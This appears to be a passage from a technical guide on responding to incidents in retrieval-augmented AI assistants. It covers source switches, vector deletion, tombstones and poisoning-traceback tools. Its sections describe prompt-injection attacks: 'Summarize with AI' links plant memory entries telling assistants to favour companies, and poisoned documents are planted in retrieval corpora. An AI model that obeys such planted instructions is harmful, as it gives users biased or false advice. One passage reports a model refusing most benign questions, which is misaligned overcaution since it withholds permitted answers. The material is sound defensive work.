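In one test, the person changed what "important" and similar terms meant. A memory that missed every change (m = 1) was right 7.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for one that detected nearly every change and used a language model to work out the new value. Better detection didn't help because the model's replacement values were so often wrong. Across the study, four open-weight models correctly worked out at most 25% of the changed values that depended on such definitions, while exact calculation got at least 91% right. Having the model write a small program to compute the value removed most of this difference in accuracy, and a Claude model that was given every relevant record was nearly as accurate as exact calculation.

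The housing authority's overview of subsidies is simpler than those lists, but it also contains figures that must be exact. Staff should withdraw it immediately, without waiting for a replacement, and have ordinary software copy the limits from the agency's table. The MemShift paper describes a system called MemoRepair that likewise withdraws everything derived from an invalidated source before rebuilding what it can. MemoRepair assumes that the provenance records are complete.

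A model may have used text it didn't cite. In the MemShift tests, a system that tracked only the records the model had cited could also miss new records that later became relevant. The lineage of a summary should therefore include every chunk that the software passed to the model, not only the chunks the model cited.

### Memory that outlasts the page

In February 2026, Microsoft described how companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to plant entries in the memory of people's AI assistants. The button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and either to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

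If the assistant complied, the entry stayed in the visitor's account and could affect conversations weeks later. Taking down the web page or blocking the company's site from search would not remove the entry, which the assistant reads without returning to the page. An entry that only praises a site might have little effect while the site is blocked, but it would give the site an advantage again as soon as the block ended.

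In 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. All came from real businesses rather than scammers. Microsoft counted attempts, and reports that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The evidence shows that companies want to do this and have easy tools for it, but not how many people received biased advice as a result.

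Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also provides searches that security teams can use to find suspicious links in email and chat and see who clicked them. An organisation that runs its own assistant can do better by storing the source of each memory entry. The housing authority could then find every entry that came from the supplier's feed, including one recording that a tenant was not eligible.

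### When the remaining records reveal the secret

If staff disable a source because it exposed confidential information, clearing every derived copy may not be enough, because other records can imply the same information. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemCut* with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. One type of secret could be inferred only by combining several messages: a contract named a firm, a filing named its owner, and dinner records named the owner's spouse.

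The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. They then asked a multiple-choice question, first letting the assistant use its own search and then giving the same model all the surviving records relevant to the secret. In a system that stores each message separately, accuracy with the assistant's own search fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, depending on the model. When the model received the surviving records directly, accuracy was still 96–99%.

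Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a language model from 20 candidates, still left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable across the five systems in the study. Deleting the right five or fewer messages would have made any one secret unrecoverable, but the search often failed to find them.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations to make the secrets possible to infer, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary records reveal private facts. But they do show that an assistant's failure to answer is poor evidence of deletion. If one of the housing authority's old tickets reveals a tenant's illness, her requests for a ramp and for hospital parking may reveal it too. Staff would need to search by her name and case number as well as by the text of the ticket.

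### What commercial switches leave behind

Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery is similar to a switch for disabling a single source. An administrator can use it to hide one SharePoint site from Copilot and organisation-wide search without changing who may open the files. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the change can take more than a week to reach search and Copilot if the site has over 500,000 items. The delay also depends on how many sites are being updated at once, and Microsoft gives no figure for smaller sites.

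The likely reason is that the setting works on individual files. Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) explains that the setting adds a flag to each file in the site, and those flags have to reach the search index. A check on the source itself would avoid this delay. A week is too long for a confidentiality problem on a very large site, so the administrator should remove people's access to the site in the meantime.

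For about two years, the setting also did not stop Copilot from finding a restricted file that the user had recently viewed, edited or shared. This was inconvenient during an incident, because the people who have just worked on a bad document are the most likely to ask about it.

On 14 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would close this exception and planned to finish by late July. On 4 August it moved the completion date to late September. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* reported that deployment had begun. The September date has passed, but there appears to be no public confirmation that every customer has the change. An administrator can check by opening a harmless file on a restricted site and then asking Copilot about it.

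Even after the change, the setting doesn't affect searches made from within the site, and Copilot can still summarise a document that the user has open. The content also stays in the search index, so investigators can still find it with Microsoft's tools for legal searches.

Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a faster control, which takes effect within an hour. It limits organisation-wide search to a list of up to 100 approved sites, but files that people have previously accessed remain available to them. Organisations cannot newly enable the control after 31 July 2026, and Microsoft will retire it by 31 January 2027 (Microsoft, 2026).

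Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, can delete a data source and keep its embeddings. According to AWS's *Delete a data source from your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, Bedrock removes the source's data from the vector store if the source's deletion policy is "Delete" and leaves it there if the policy is "Retain". Any other application that searches the same store could still retrieve the retained embeddings.

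According to AWS's *How do I resolve the "Failed to delete knowledge base" error*, the default deletion policy is "Delete", but deletion can fail if Bedrock has lost access to the vector store. The source then has the status "DELETE_UNSUCCESSFUL". Operators should look up the policy before an incident and check the vector store itself afterwards.

Google Cloud's *Delete a data store* warns that deleting a data store from Gemini Enterprise can take days, and tells customers who want to keep their app to unlink the data store from it first. Unlinking is probably the better emergency measure, though Google doesn't say how long it takes to work. Google also has a command to empty a data store, but by default it only lists what it would delete, according to Google Cloud's *Purge data from a first-party data store*. Someone in a hurry could see the list and wrongly assume that the documents were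 gone.

In Azure AI Search, deleting the original file may leave its text searchable. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* explains that the software that copies files into the index does not detect deletions unless the operator sets a deletion policy. The policy has to be in place from the first run, because files deleted before it was set stay in the index even after it is added. In that case, Microsoft suggests building a new index. The policy also doesn't work when one file produces several search entries, so an operator who indexes chunks separately should check whether it covers them.

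An operator can delete those leftover entries directly. Microsoft notes that a delete request returns a success code even if no entry has the requested identifier, so a mistyped identifier produces the same reply as a real deletion. Staff should then look up the entry to confirm that the system can't find it.

### How deletion works in a vector index

Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, short for hierarchical navigable small world. Each embedding is a point with links to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts in a sparse upper layer, follows links towards the question's embedding, and moves down to the bottom layer, which contains every point.

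A search may pass through a point from the supplier's feed to reach a point from the statutes. If the database removed the feed's point immediately, some searches might no longer reach the statute. The quick alternative is to mark the point as deleted and stop returning it. *MERIT* (2026) explains that the point's links stay in the index until a later clean-up, called consolidation.

Studies disagree about the effect of marking alone. *ANNLib* (2026) found that searches missed many more of the right results as marked points accumulated, and that consolidation largely restored quality to the level of a newly built index. In *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025), marking gave better results than any other method, including periodic rebuilding, but its searches eventually needed about three times as many comparisons as those using the paper's own method.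 The results may differ because searches in the second study could pass through marked points without getting stuck.

An embedding marked as deleted may remain in the index for a long time. *SVFusion* (2026) gives 20% as an example of the share of deleted points that triggers a full consolidation. The supplier's feed makes up only 10% of the housing authority's index, so deleting all of it would not reach that threshold. Leaving the embeddings in place is acceptable for a wrong income limit, but not for text the authority has a duty to erase.

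Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, argue that deleted records continue to influence search results. They deleted records in 270 trials across five vector databases, and no deleted record reappeared in the results. But the average position of the top five results moved after a deletion. In 53 of 54 comparisons, it moved more than when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. They attribute this to links that the deleted record left behind.

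The study is good evidence that these databases reliably hide deleted records, but weak evidence that the records still have an influence. Even a perfect deletion of the top result would change the top five, because another record has to take its place, while deleting a record outside the top five normally doesn't change them. The change also persisted when the researchers completely rebuilt the index, which should remove any leftover links.

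### Tombstones that survive a rebuild

Suppose the housing authority turns off the feed on 20 November. On 1 December a disk fails, and staff restore the backup from 15 November. The backup contains the supplier's chunks and a status database that still lists the feed as "on". The assistant appears to work normally and gives tenants the false limit again.

To prevent this, the authority needs to record each revocation in a tombstone, a lasting marker stored outside both the index and the ordinary backups. (Some database engineers also use the word for deletion marks inside an index, but a rebuild removes those.) After a restore, staff should keep the assistant closed to users until the software has reapplied every tombstone. If the software can't read the tombstones, it should leave all sources off.

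Rebuilding the index from the original files may give the chunks new identifiers, because the software cuts and embeds the text again. A tombstone that names only chunk 2's old identifier would then match nothing, so it should also name the source, the batch, the document and version, and the hash of the file. The hash would catch the same file under another name, but only revoking the batch or source would catch an edited copy.

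Tombstones have to last longer than any backup or archive that someone might reload the text from. If the authority keeps yearly archives for seven years, a tombstone that expires after 90 days is useless against most of them.

### Erasing data while keeping evidence

After an incident, investigators want to know exactly what the assistant retrieved and who received it. Some memory systems are well suited to this work. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one called Kumiho, which never changes an old revision, so an auditor can see the complete history. It tags the active revision and leaves deprecated memories out of normal searches.

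This is ideal for the supplier's income limits but much less suitable for a support ticket about a tenant's illness. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and hiding the ticket from search does not erase it. The right has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs for legal claims, so a lawyer may have to decide whether the authority can keep a copy and for how long.

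The authority can reduce the conflict by keeping the sensitive text separate from the record of how it was handled. A log can record that the assistant retrieved ticket 8812 at 10:14 for a certain user, and that staff erased the ticket the next day, without repeating what the tenant wrote. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests several ways to do this, including removing sensitive fields, keeping records for a shorter time, and logging only a reference to material stored under separate controls. It also accepts that some records should be deleted irreversibly or never collected, even if that makes a later investigation harder.

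If the authority has grounds to keep the ticket itself, it should move a single copy to restricted storage that no search software can read, with a named custodian and a deletion date. It should then erase the other copies, including the embedding. Old backups are difficult to edit, so it is usually more practical to let them expire on schedule and apply the tombstones if anyone restores a backup.

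The tombstone can itself disclose personal data. A hash of a long ticket reveals practically nothing, but a hash of a short entry such as a date of birth is easy to reverse, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can try them all. For short entries, the tombstone should instead use an identifier that has no meaning outside the authority's records.

### Testing every path with a harmless marker

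Staff can test for remaining copies by giving a source a marker before disabling it. The marker should be an invented sentence that nobody could mistake for advice, such as "The housing office keeps Quillmere forms in cabinet 7316." Staff can recognise the invented name and arbitrary number even if a summary rewords the rest. A knowledge graph is also likely to merge the sentence into an existing description, because other documents discuss the housing office. Each source should have its own marker so that staff can trace any that reappear.

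1. Add the sentence to a test document and send it through the normal admission process.
2. With the source on, confirm that the marker appears in each kind of copy listed below. If it never reached the cache, its absence later proves nothing.
3. Turn off the source and run the checks immediately, again after the expected enforcement delay, and again the next day.
4. Turn the source back on, confirm that the marker returns, and then erase the test document.

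| Path | Check while the source is off |
|---|---|
| Live search | Ask about Quillmere forms in several wordings and read the retrieval log |
| Cached answers | Repeat, word for word, a question asked before the switch |
| Summaries | Search the stored summaries for "Quillmere" and "7316" |
| Graph descriptions | Search the whole text sent to the model, including the parts outside the chunks |
| Assistant memory | Open a new conversation from the test account, and read its saved entries |
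| Search replicas | Query each replica directly |
| Backups | Restore one to a closed copy of the system, reapply the tombstones and ask again |
| Index rebuild | Rebuild a closed copy from the original files and ask again |
| Saved answers | Paste a test answer into another source beforehand, and see whether staff can find it |

Asking the assistant is the least reliable of these checks, so staff should search the stores and the captured text directly wherever they can.

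One marker also can't show that the switch worked for the whole source, because an update that failed partway may have disabled the test document but left other chunks searchable. Staff should also count the source's chunks that a search can still return, and the count should be zero.

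## Handling an incident from first report to restored source

The housing authority should decide the order of the response steps before anyone complains, because some steps destroy information that later steps need. Without a set order, staff can lose an hour deciding what to do first, even if they have a working switch and a way to find leftover copies.

1. Confirm the bad answer. Staff find the tenant's conversation in the log and compare its income limit with the agency's official notice.
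2. Preserve the logs. They copy the conversation, the full text that the model received and the current list of enabled sources, and pause automatic deletion.
3. Choose a scope. They pick the source, batch or document that the evidence supports.
4. Disable it. They turn off the feed, check that searches no longer return its chunks and empty the answer cache.
5. Trace the error. They look for other documents that contain it and for every answer that used them.
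6. Clean up. They correct or revoke the bad documents and clear the derived copies.
7. Notify people. They tell the tenants who may have received the false limit, the supplier, and any regulator that the law requires them to inform.
8. Restore the source. They test the repaired feed in a closed copy of the system, then turn it back on.

The first four steps should take minutes. Staff shouldn't try to confirm the complaint by asking the assistant again, because it may answer correctly the second time. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping a model's raw output for the same reason. Its list of what to log includes the time, the user's identity, the prompt, the answer, the model version, the retrieved documents and a session number that connects records from different systems.

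Preserving the logs first causes little delay, because staff need to save only what the system would soon delete and can copy the feed in the afternoon. They may also have to start notifying people before they finish looking for other errors, because a tenant whose application is due tomorrow needs the right limit today.

### Gaps in a published playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes a short playbook called "Poison-RAG Detection and Response". In it, software inspects new tags, the labels that describe an item. If a tag looks suspicious, the software temporarily removes the item from the index and alerts the metadata team. Someone reviews and corrects the tags, the software rebuilds the index, and the team logs the incident.

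The playbook draws on research into recommender systems, where a competitor might alter tags to push a rival's product down the rankings. Quarantining one item is a sensible response to that attack, but here it would leave three more false chunks from the supplier's delivery in the corpus.

The framework covers most of the missing steps elsewhere, in its general advice.

| Step | Poison-RAG playbook | General advice in the same framework |
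|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Software flags a tag | Take user complaints too, and have people review flagged cases |
| Preserve logs | No copies; the log entry comes last | Make forensic copies before containment |
| Choose a scope | Always one item | For RAG, consider "data source quarantine" |
| Disable | Remove the item from the index | Isolate the affected component |
| Trace | No step | Examine database queries and the order of retrievals |
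| Clean up | Correct the tags and rebuild the index | Remove poisoned data and rebuild embeddings |
| Notify | The metadata team only | Users and regulators |
| Restore | No test after the rebuild | Return in phases, with tests, approvals and extra monitoring |

A team that loads only the playbook into its response software will miss these steps, which appear elsewhere in the framework. The most serious flaw is that the log entry comes after staff have edited the tags and replaced the embeddings. The playbook also has no step for notifying users, which is odd because the same document's playbook for stolen cloud credentials includes a step for informing regulators and customers.

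The gaps are easy to fill because the playbook uses CACAO, a standard format that lets steps run in parallel and lets one playbook start another. The authority could copy the logs and turn off the feed at the same time, then start a separate playbook for tracing.

### Finding the documents responsible

The citation in the tenant's answer leads to only one document, which may not be the one that influenced the answer. Researchers have built several tools to find the other documents that contributed.

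*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. The software retrieves the top k documents for the question, and a language model judges whether each one encourages the reported answer, with instructions to ignore whether that answer is true. The software sets aside the documents that encourage the answer and searches again, because removing five false documents may bring up a sixth. It stops once it has found k documents that do not encourage the answer.

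The tests of RAGForensics covered three attack methods on each of three question sets, with 50 successful attacks for each combination. The attacks normally planted five documents per question. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the documents correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the sound ones. When the planted documents contained text designed to fool the judging model, the highest miss rate rose only to 4.7%. A simpler method, asking the answering model which documents it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the documents planted with PoisonedRAG's methods.

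The tool can also help staff tell poisoning from a model's own mistake. They remove the flagged documents and ask the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack did not cause it.

RAGForensics can't trace an attack that aims for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. It also depends on the complaint being right. If a tenant insists that a correct income limit is wrong, the software would flag every sound document that supports the limit, because it is instructed to ignore the truth. The main tests didn't cover this case because they used only answers that an attack had changed.

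A long document may contain only one bad line. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that tries to find that line. It stores the exact prompt behind every answer. After a complaint, it blanks out part of the stored prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. It first blanks out the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If that fails, it tries up to five whole passages, then up to five sentences and 12 shorter phrases, and finally trims the best candidate.

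For the tenant's complaint, this would probably lead to "41,200". Staff could then find that figure throughout the corpus with an ordinary text search.

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with two question sets, five attacks and six models. They scored how closely the characters it highlighted matched the planted ones, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, a set of questions from a search engine. RAGForensics scored at most 0.34, mainly because it flags whole passages.

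These scores cover only answers that repeated a planted claim. On MS-MARCO, 25% to 48% of the answers from five of the models matched none of the planted claims, so there was nothing to trace. The sixth model, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time across the two sets, and a refusal contains no wrong figure. RAGCharacter also can't find a false chunk that didn't reach the prompt, and is weaker when an attacker spreads a false claim over several places.

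Both tools wait for someone to report a bad answer. TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe, tries to detect poisoning before the model answers. It calculates how strongly each token in the retrieved documents affects the model's tendency to begin with "Yes, the answer is:":

influence of a token = size of the gradient of log P("Yes, the answer is:") with respect to the token's embedding

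The gradient measures how much the probability would change if the embedding changed slightly. TRACE keeps words and phrases that are influential in several documents, then repeats the calculation with each of them as the target. TRACE raises an alarm if influential words still recur across documents.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models, planting five documents per question and retrieving five. The most sensitive setting caught over 90% of the attacks in nearly every test. A more balanced setting, tested on three of the models, caught 88% on average but also flagged 13% of questions with no planted documents. At 600 questions an hour, that would mean about 79 false alarms an hour on a clean corpus. They therefore recommend it only as a first screen.

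TRACE is an especially poor fit for the housing authority because it looks for agreement between documents, and the authority wants its sources to agree. In 17 cases where at least three sound documents supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE can also miss a single planted document.

| | RAGForensics | RAGCharacter | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | After a complaint | After a complaint | Before the answer |
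| What it needs | The corpus and any capable model | The stored prompt and the original model | Access to the model's internals |
| What it finds | Documents | The words responsible | A suspicious set of documents, and often the attacker's answer |
| What it misses | Attacks with no particular wrong answer | Text that didn't reach the prompt | A lone false document |

The authority may not need these tools for the supplier's delivery, because its provenance records list all 400 chunks and staff can compare every figure with the agency's notice. Tracing software is more useful when nobody recorded the batches or when the same false text may have come through several sources. All three studies used deliberately planted false documents, so it is less clear how well the tools would find a clerk's typing error.

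### How many people get the wrong answer

Suppose the delivery becomes searchable at 09:00 on a busy day. The assistant answers 600 questions an hour, and 12 of them (2%) are about the subsidy. It caches each answer for an hour.

| Time | Event | Exposed answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The false chunks go live | 0 |
| 11:20 | A tenant complains | 28 |
| 11:35 | Staff turn off the feed | 31 |
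| 12:35 | The last cached answer expires | Up to 43 |

The feed was live for 155 minutes, so:

answers before the switch = 12 × 155 / 60 = 31

answers from the cache afterwards ≤ 12 × 1 = 12

This assumes that questions arrive evenly and that every answer about the subsidy uses the false limit. Korn found that a single plain false passage misled an ordinary system only about half the time, so the real number could be much lower. The 12 is also a maximum, because the assistant reuses a cached answer only when a new question matches an old one.

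| What staff do differently | Before the switch | From the cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | Up to 12 | Up to 43 |
| Turn off the feed the moment the tenant complains | 28 | Up to 12 | Up to 40 |
| Empty the cache at 11:35, just after turning off the feed | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Detect the error at 09:30 and turn off the feed at 09:45 | 9 | Up to 12 | Up to 21 |
| Detect it at 09:30 and also empty the cache | 9 | 0 | 9 |

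Even an instant response to the complaint would have prevented only three exposed answers. Emptying the cache could have prevented up to 12, and detecting the error at 09:30 would have prevented 22. The authority should therefore put more effort into noticing errors than into responding to complaints a few minutes faster.

Software can catch errors in figures by asking the assistant about 50 important ones every half hour and comparing the answers with official tables. This would add 100 questions an hour, which seems manageable. The test questions have to bypass the cache, or the software may check old answers. A fixed list will miss errors in figures that aren't on it.

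The timeline is fairly optimistic, because in it someone complains on the first morning. A tenant who is told that she earns too much may give up without complaining. If nobody complained for five eight-hour days, the assistant would give 480 exposed answers.

### Who may turn off a source

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes a sample responsibility table in which an engineer takes a model offline, an incident commander is accountable and the legal team advises. The table has no row for disabling a data source. Following the same process for a source would be too slow, since disabling one is a smaller step and easy to undo. One duty officer, acting alone, should be able to disable a source for a few hours.

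How much evidence the officer needs depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the source contains the suspected error, H the hourly harm if the error is there and the source stays on, and L the hourly harm from losing the source's sound text. Leaving the source on has an expected cost of p × H, and turning it off costs L. The officer should turn it off when

p > L / H

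If a wrong income limit does 20 times as much harm as losing the source, a 5% chance that the limit is wrong is enough to justify disabling the source. If the error would do less harm than losing the source, disabling all of it is never worthwhile, and the officer should look for a way to disable only part of it. Nobody can measure either harm precisely, but the authority can agree on rough values for each source in advance, so that a junior employee doesn't have to guess during an incident.

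| Evidence | What the duty officer may do alone |
|---|---|
| A logged answer contradicts an official notice, and the log shows its source | Disable the source for four hours |
| The publisher reports a break-in | Disable the source until someone has checked it |
| A complaint about an eviction deadline that nobody can check within ten minutes | Disable the source for four hours and keep checking |
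| A complaint about a minor matter, with nothing in the records to support it | Leave the source on and ask its owner |
| An alarm from software, with no complaint | Quarantine the new delivery |

After four hours, a second person from outside the programme should review the decision. The assistant needs the statutes for many subjects, so the authority could require two people for decisions about them from the start, provided both are always on call.

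### Provoked shutdowns and quiet removals

If one officer can disable a source on a 5% suspicion, an attacker may try to get a good source turned off by sending false complaints or planting an obvious error in it. Tracing software could make this easier, since RAGForensics flags sound documents when the complaint is false. Cui and Liu assume that users report honestly and exclude deliberately false reports from their study.

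The best protection against false complaints is for staff to judge each one by what they can verify, regardless of how many arrive. If an agency's notice confirms a limit, a hundred messages claiming the limit is wrong are not evidence against it. Software alarms should never disable an established source on their own, because an attacker can test what triggers them.

A planted error is harder to dismiss, because it shows that someone without permission can write to the source. Turning off the source is then justified, even if the attacker wanted it offline. The operator has to close the way in before restoring the source, or the attacker can cause another outage at any time. An attacker with write access could already take one topic offline by planting a blocker document, but the switch lets them take the whole source offline.

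An insider could also misuse the switch. Suppose a manager dislikes a document that explains how tenants can claim compensation for late repairs. She disables it, citing "possible errors", and the assistant then tells people it has no information on the subject. Nobody outside the office knows the document existed, so nobody complains.

The authority can make this much harder by logging every change of status where the person making it can't edit the record. Each entry should give a name, a reason and the evidence. The software should notify the document's owner at once and add the case to a list that someone outside the programme reviews each week. A public body could also publish the list of disabled sources, except any whose name would reveal confidential information.

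When the four hours run out, the software should alert a more senior person and leave the source off. Turning it back on automatically would stop a manager from hiding a document indefinitely, but it would also restore a dangerous source if the reviewer was ill.

These rules have to cover more than the switch, because the manager could get the same result by changing the document's status to "superseded", bringing forward its end date or lowering its rank. Reviewers should look at every change that keeps a document out of answers. They will still miss some misuse, particularly if they depend on the manager for promotion.

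### Which official reports the law requires

A wrong income limit would probably not trigger a general duty to report an AI incident, but the authority should still tell tenants. It can use the logs to contact people who signed in, and post a dated notice for the rest: "Between 09:00 and 12:35 on 3 November, our assistant may have given an income limit that was too low. If it told you that you could not apply, please check again."

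If the assistant exposed personal data, such as an old support ticket about a tenant's illness, the organisation may have to report the breach. The General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, all 50 US states have breach-notification laws, and the health-privacy law HIPAA has its own rules. The coalition's framework also lists CIRCIA, a 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Its reporting duties depend on a final rule from the government's cybersecurity agency, so an operator should check that rule's status.

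Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what counts as serious under the Commission's draft guidance: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

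An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, though many guides still give August 2026 as the starting date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The stand-alone group includes some systems that affect access to essential services.

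It is less clear whether this also postponed Article 73. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law, describes 11 changes but gives no new date for that article. The reporting duty arguably began in August 2026 as planned. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems haven't started, so it probably has little practical effect yet. A provider with a serious incident should ask a lawyer instead of relying on the delay.

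The housing assistant may not be high-risk, because it answers general questions and the provenance records list deciding applications as a prohibited use of the supplier's documents. If staff started using its answers to reject applicants, the authority would have to reconsider whether it is high-risk.

National Law Review reports that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including incident reporting by makers of the largest ones, were not delayed. A housing authority that only uses such a model doesn't have that reporting duty. Financial firms must report major technology incidents under a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that these firms must file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory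 loan decisions.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended law makes the EU's AI Office the supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office will receive serious-incident reports for the systems it supervises.

### Conditions for restoring a source

Staff will feel pressure to turn the feed back on as soon as the supplier sends a corrected file. They should first be able to answer yes to five questions:

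- Do they know how the false limit got in?
- Has the supplier closed that route, for example by replacing stolen passwords or correcting its spreadsheet?
- Has the corrected delivery passed the normal admission checks, including a comparison of every income limit with the agency's notice?
- Have they cleared the derived copies and revoked version 7 of the document, so that it can't return with the feed?
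- Does the assistant answer the original question correctly in a closed copy of the system with the feed on?

Staff need to repeat the last check, because if the assistant still gave the false limit one time in ten, a single test would miss the problem 90% of the time. The chance of missing it in n independent tests is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29. Detecting an error that occurs one time in 100 with the same confidence takes about 300 tests. Staff should vary the wording and household size, because repeating an identical question tests only one search.

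Someone other than the officer who disabled the feed should approve its return. The authority can restore the older deliveries first and add the corrected one after a day without problems. During that day, the half-hourly test questions should include the one the tenant originally asked.

When nobody can find the cause, staff can readmit only the documents they have checked individually and leave the rest disabled. For the supplier's feed, this might mean restoring a few tables of income limits and doing without thousands of chunks that tenants rarely need.

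### Drills with measurable targets

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an incident scenario every quarter, and separately practising technical tasks and measuring response times. It doesn't give target times, but the housing authority could derive them from its own traffic. At 12 subsidy questions an hour, every five minutes of delay means one more exposed answer.

| What to measure | Possible target |
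|---|---|
| Time from complaint to decision | 10 minutes |
| Time from the order until searches stop returning the source | 10 seconds |
| Time from the switch to an empty cache | 1 minute |
| Planted test documents that staff find | All 10, within two hours |
| Time to list every answer that used the source | 1 hour |
| Accuracy on questions that don't need the source | No lower than before the drill |
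| Time to restore the source after a successful repair | 1 working day |

Staff should use harmless invented facts for these drills and run them in a closed copy of the system unless they are testing the live switch. At least one drill a year should take place while the person who knows the system best is away, so that the authority learns before a real incident whether only one engineer can find the retrieval log.

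Some drills should test judgement as well as speed. In one, staff receive 20 angry complaints about an income limit that is correct, and they pass if they leave the source on. In another, a manager hides a sound document without telling the reviewers, and the authority measures how many days they take to notice.
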